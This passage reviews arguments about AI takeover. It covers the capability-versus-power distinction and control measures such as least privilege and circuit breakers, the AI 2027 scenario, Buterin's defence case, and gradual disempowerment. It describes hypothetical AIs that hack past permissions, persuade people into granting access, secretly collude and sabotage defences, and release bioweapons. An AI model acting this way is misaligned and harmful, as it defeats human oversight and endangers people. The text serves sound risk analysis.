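In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor use a similar doubt to propose what to control. They distinguish a system's capability, which is what it can do when someone sets it a task, from its power, which is how much it can change in the world. A brilliant financial adviser may know exactly how to invest your savings but can't move any of the money until you sign the form.

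On this view, "superintelligence" combines capability and power, which needn't go together. People could build very capable systems and still decide how much money, access and authority to give them. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response to the essay, reports that Narayanan and Kapoor expect control to stay mainly with people and organisations, and expect controlling AI to become a growing share of human work.

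They have ordinary engineering methods in mind. Under the principle of least privilege, for example, each program gets only the access it needs for its job, so an AI that schedules deliveries can't also change the company's bank details. Circuit breakers automatically stop a system when it behaves abnormally, and auditors later check what it did. None of these methods requires anyone to know whether the AI has good intentions.

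The distinction is sound, and any argument that infers control directly from great intelligence has a gap. But some capabilities let a system take power that nobody granted. Computers enforce most software permissions, and a skilled hacker can get around them, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face in July 2026. A persuasive AI might also convince someone to grant it more permissions. Least privilege therefore works best while the AI is worse at breaking security than people, perhaps helped by other AIs, are at maintaining it.

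### Would the defenders have strong AI?

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario with a good ending and a bad one. In the bad ending, an AI called Consensus-1 secretly spreads a dozen biological weapons in major cities in 2030. It triggers them with a chemical spray, and drones hunt down the survivors.

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replied to *AI 2027* in July 2025. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, reposted the reply and added his own objections. Buterin's main complaint is that the leading AI gains godlike powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve. Yet in the same scenario, medicine has cured cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters in our buildings.

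He estimates what such defences could do against an airborne disease. Cleaner indoor air might cut transmission to a quarter. Tests that told people at once that they were infected might cut it to a third of that, and a modest boost to the immune system might divide it by another 1.5. Together they would reduce transmission by a factor of

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

which he thinks would stop even measles from spreading. He doesn't claim that people would come through an attack unharmed. They might only need to make it likely that an attack would partly fail, because an AI that already had a comfortable position might then decide not to risk one.

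Buterin makes similar arguments about hacking and persuasion. Software developers with strong AI could find the flaws in their programs before releasing them. Someone facing a superhuman persuader could check its claims with their own AI, which might be only slightly less capable. He admits that these defences depend on local security forces that the hostile AI doesn't control, computers that it can't disable all at once, and people who still want to defend themselves. The defences also become more plausible the longer the world has to prepare.

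Kokotajlo agreed that real events would probably be messier than the scenario, perhaps more like a war than a single clean strike, and that slower progress would leave more time for defence. But he doubted that the second-strongest AI would be on our side. In the scenario's bad ending, nobody learns how to make AIs loyal to anyone, and the leading companies absorb or outcompete their rivals. Even a trustworthy defending AI might lose if it were six months behind. The researcher Tom Davidson thought a six-month lag would matter little, because building factories and weapons takes years.

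Another AI researcher, Abram Demski, pointed out that the defences would come from AI. If the best systems were all secretly on the same side, they could fail to invent the crucial defence, or produce a version that didn't work. Davidson suggested asking the AI for its 50 most promising ideas for defence, asking human experts for theirs, and being suspicious if the AI had missed a good one. Kokotajlo replied that honest experts disagree about priorities all the time, so people would struggle to tell sabotage from an ordinary difference of opinion.

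Several untrustworthy AIs wouldn't necessarily cooperate. One of them might do better by exposing the rest in return for a reward from humans. Davidson thought that humans would be well placed to offer such deals, because they have courts and a record of keeping contracts, while AIs plotting a coup would have little reason to trust each other's promises. Lukas Finnveden, another researcher, was less hopeful. He doubted that humans would credibly offer a large enough share of future resources, and thought that once AIs became capable enough, humans could no longer judge which one was telling the truth.

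Buterin is right that a scenario can't let only one side benefit from AI, but his opponents are right that people may own an AI they can't rely on. Defences also don't appear just because they are possible. Yudkowsky asked why, if defence always keeps ahead, nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of psychosis brought on by AI. Much of premise 3 therefore depends on premise 2, specifically on how many of the strongest AIs would actually work for us.

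### Giving power away

Grace observes that the usual argument for AI catastrophe could also be made about corporations, which have goals of their own and abilities no individual can match. We don't expect corporations to destroy us, and she suggests this may be partly because they consist of people, who can restrain them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could remove this restraint.

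According to Kulveit and colleagues, economies and governments serve human interests partly because people vote, boycott and choose what to buy. A less obvious reason is that these systems depend on us. Consumers account for around 70 percent of spending in the American economy, and about 60 percent of national income goes to workers. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content. That reason would weaken if the government could rely on taxes from AI companies instead.

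This could happen through economic, political and cultural changes that make one another harder to resist, without any AI seizing power. A company whose managers insist on checking every decision may lose business to one that lets AI decide, which puts pressure on the managers to stop checking. Companies that have replaced their workers with AI can use their profits to lobby against laws that would bring people back. People could also lose influence over culture as AI produces more of what they read and watch.

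People might stay rich for a long time while their influence shrank. In the worst case, AI-run businesses would outbid them for land and energy until people could no longer afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think that this could end in human extinction and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it.

This argument answers Narayanan and Kapoor while accepting their premise that power is something people grant. Competition may lead people to grant it a little at a time, without anyone deciding to give up control. A small example is the software company where human review declined as AI wrote more of the code. But that company could still reverse its policy, and the argument holds only if whole societies eventually reach a point where they can't reverse such changes.

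To get to that point, AI would have to become cheaper and better than people at almost everything society needs. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. Grace adds that employers have good reason not to rely on systems whose motives they can't check. Governments could also tax AI and pay the money to citizens, although that would protect people's incomes better than their influence.

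The gradual version also changes premise 3. Its AIs don't have to defeat human opposition, because opposition never becomes strong and united enough to stop them. The two kinds of scenario can happen in sequence. Karnofsky expects people to do most of the work of making AIs numerous and putting them in charge of things, because doing so is profitable. The hostile AIs in his scenario behave well until they are ready to act together.

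All these arguments can do without a machine that can do almost anything, but each one needs other assumptions instead:

| Version of the argument | What the AI must be able to do | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Great numbers (Cold Takes) | Match people at remote work, at a very low running cost | Huge numbers of copies act together and get computers that people can't shut down |
| A modest advantage (Kokotajlo) | Do somewhat better than its opponents in technology, strategy and diplomacy | People are divided or in crisis, and enough of them help the AI |
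| Many routes | Have a fair chance on each of several routes | The routes don't all depend on something people can guard, and a failed attempt doesn't ruin the rest |
| A sudden attack, as in *AI 2027* | Overcome defences that AI has also improved | The defenders' AIs are disloyal, sabotaged or too far behind |
| Gradual delegation (Kulveit and colleagues) | Do most of society's work better or more cheaply than people | Competition keeps rewarding delegation, and people fail to reverse it in time |
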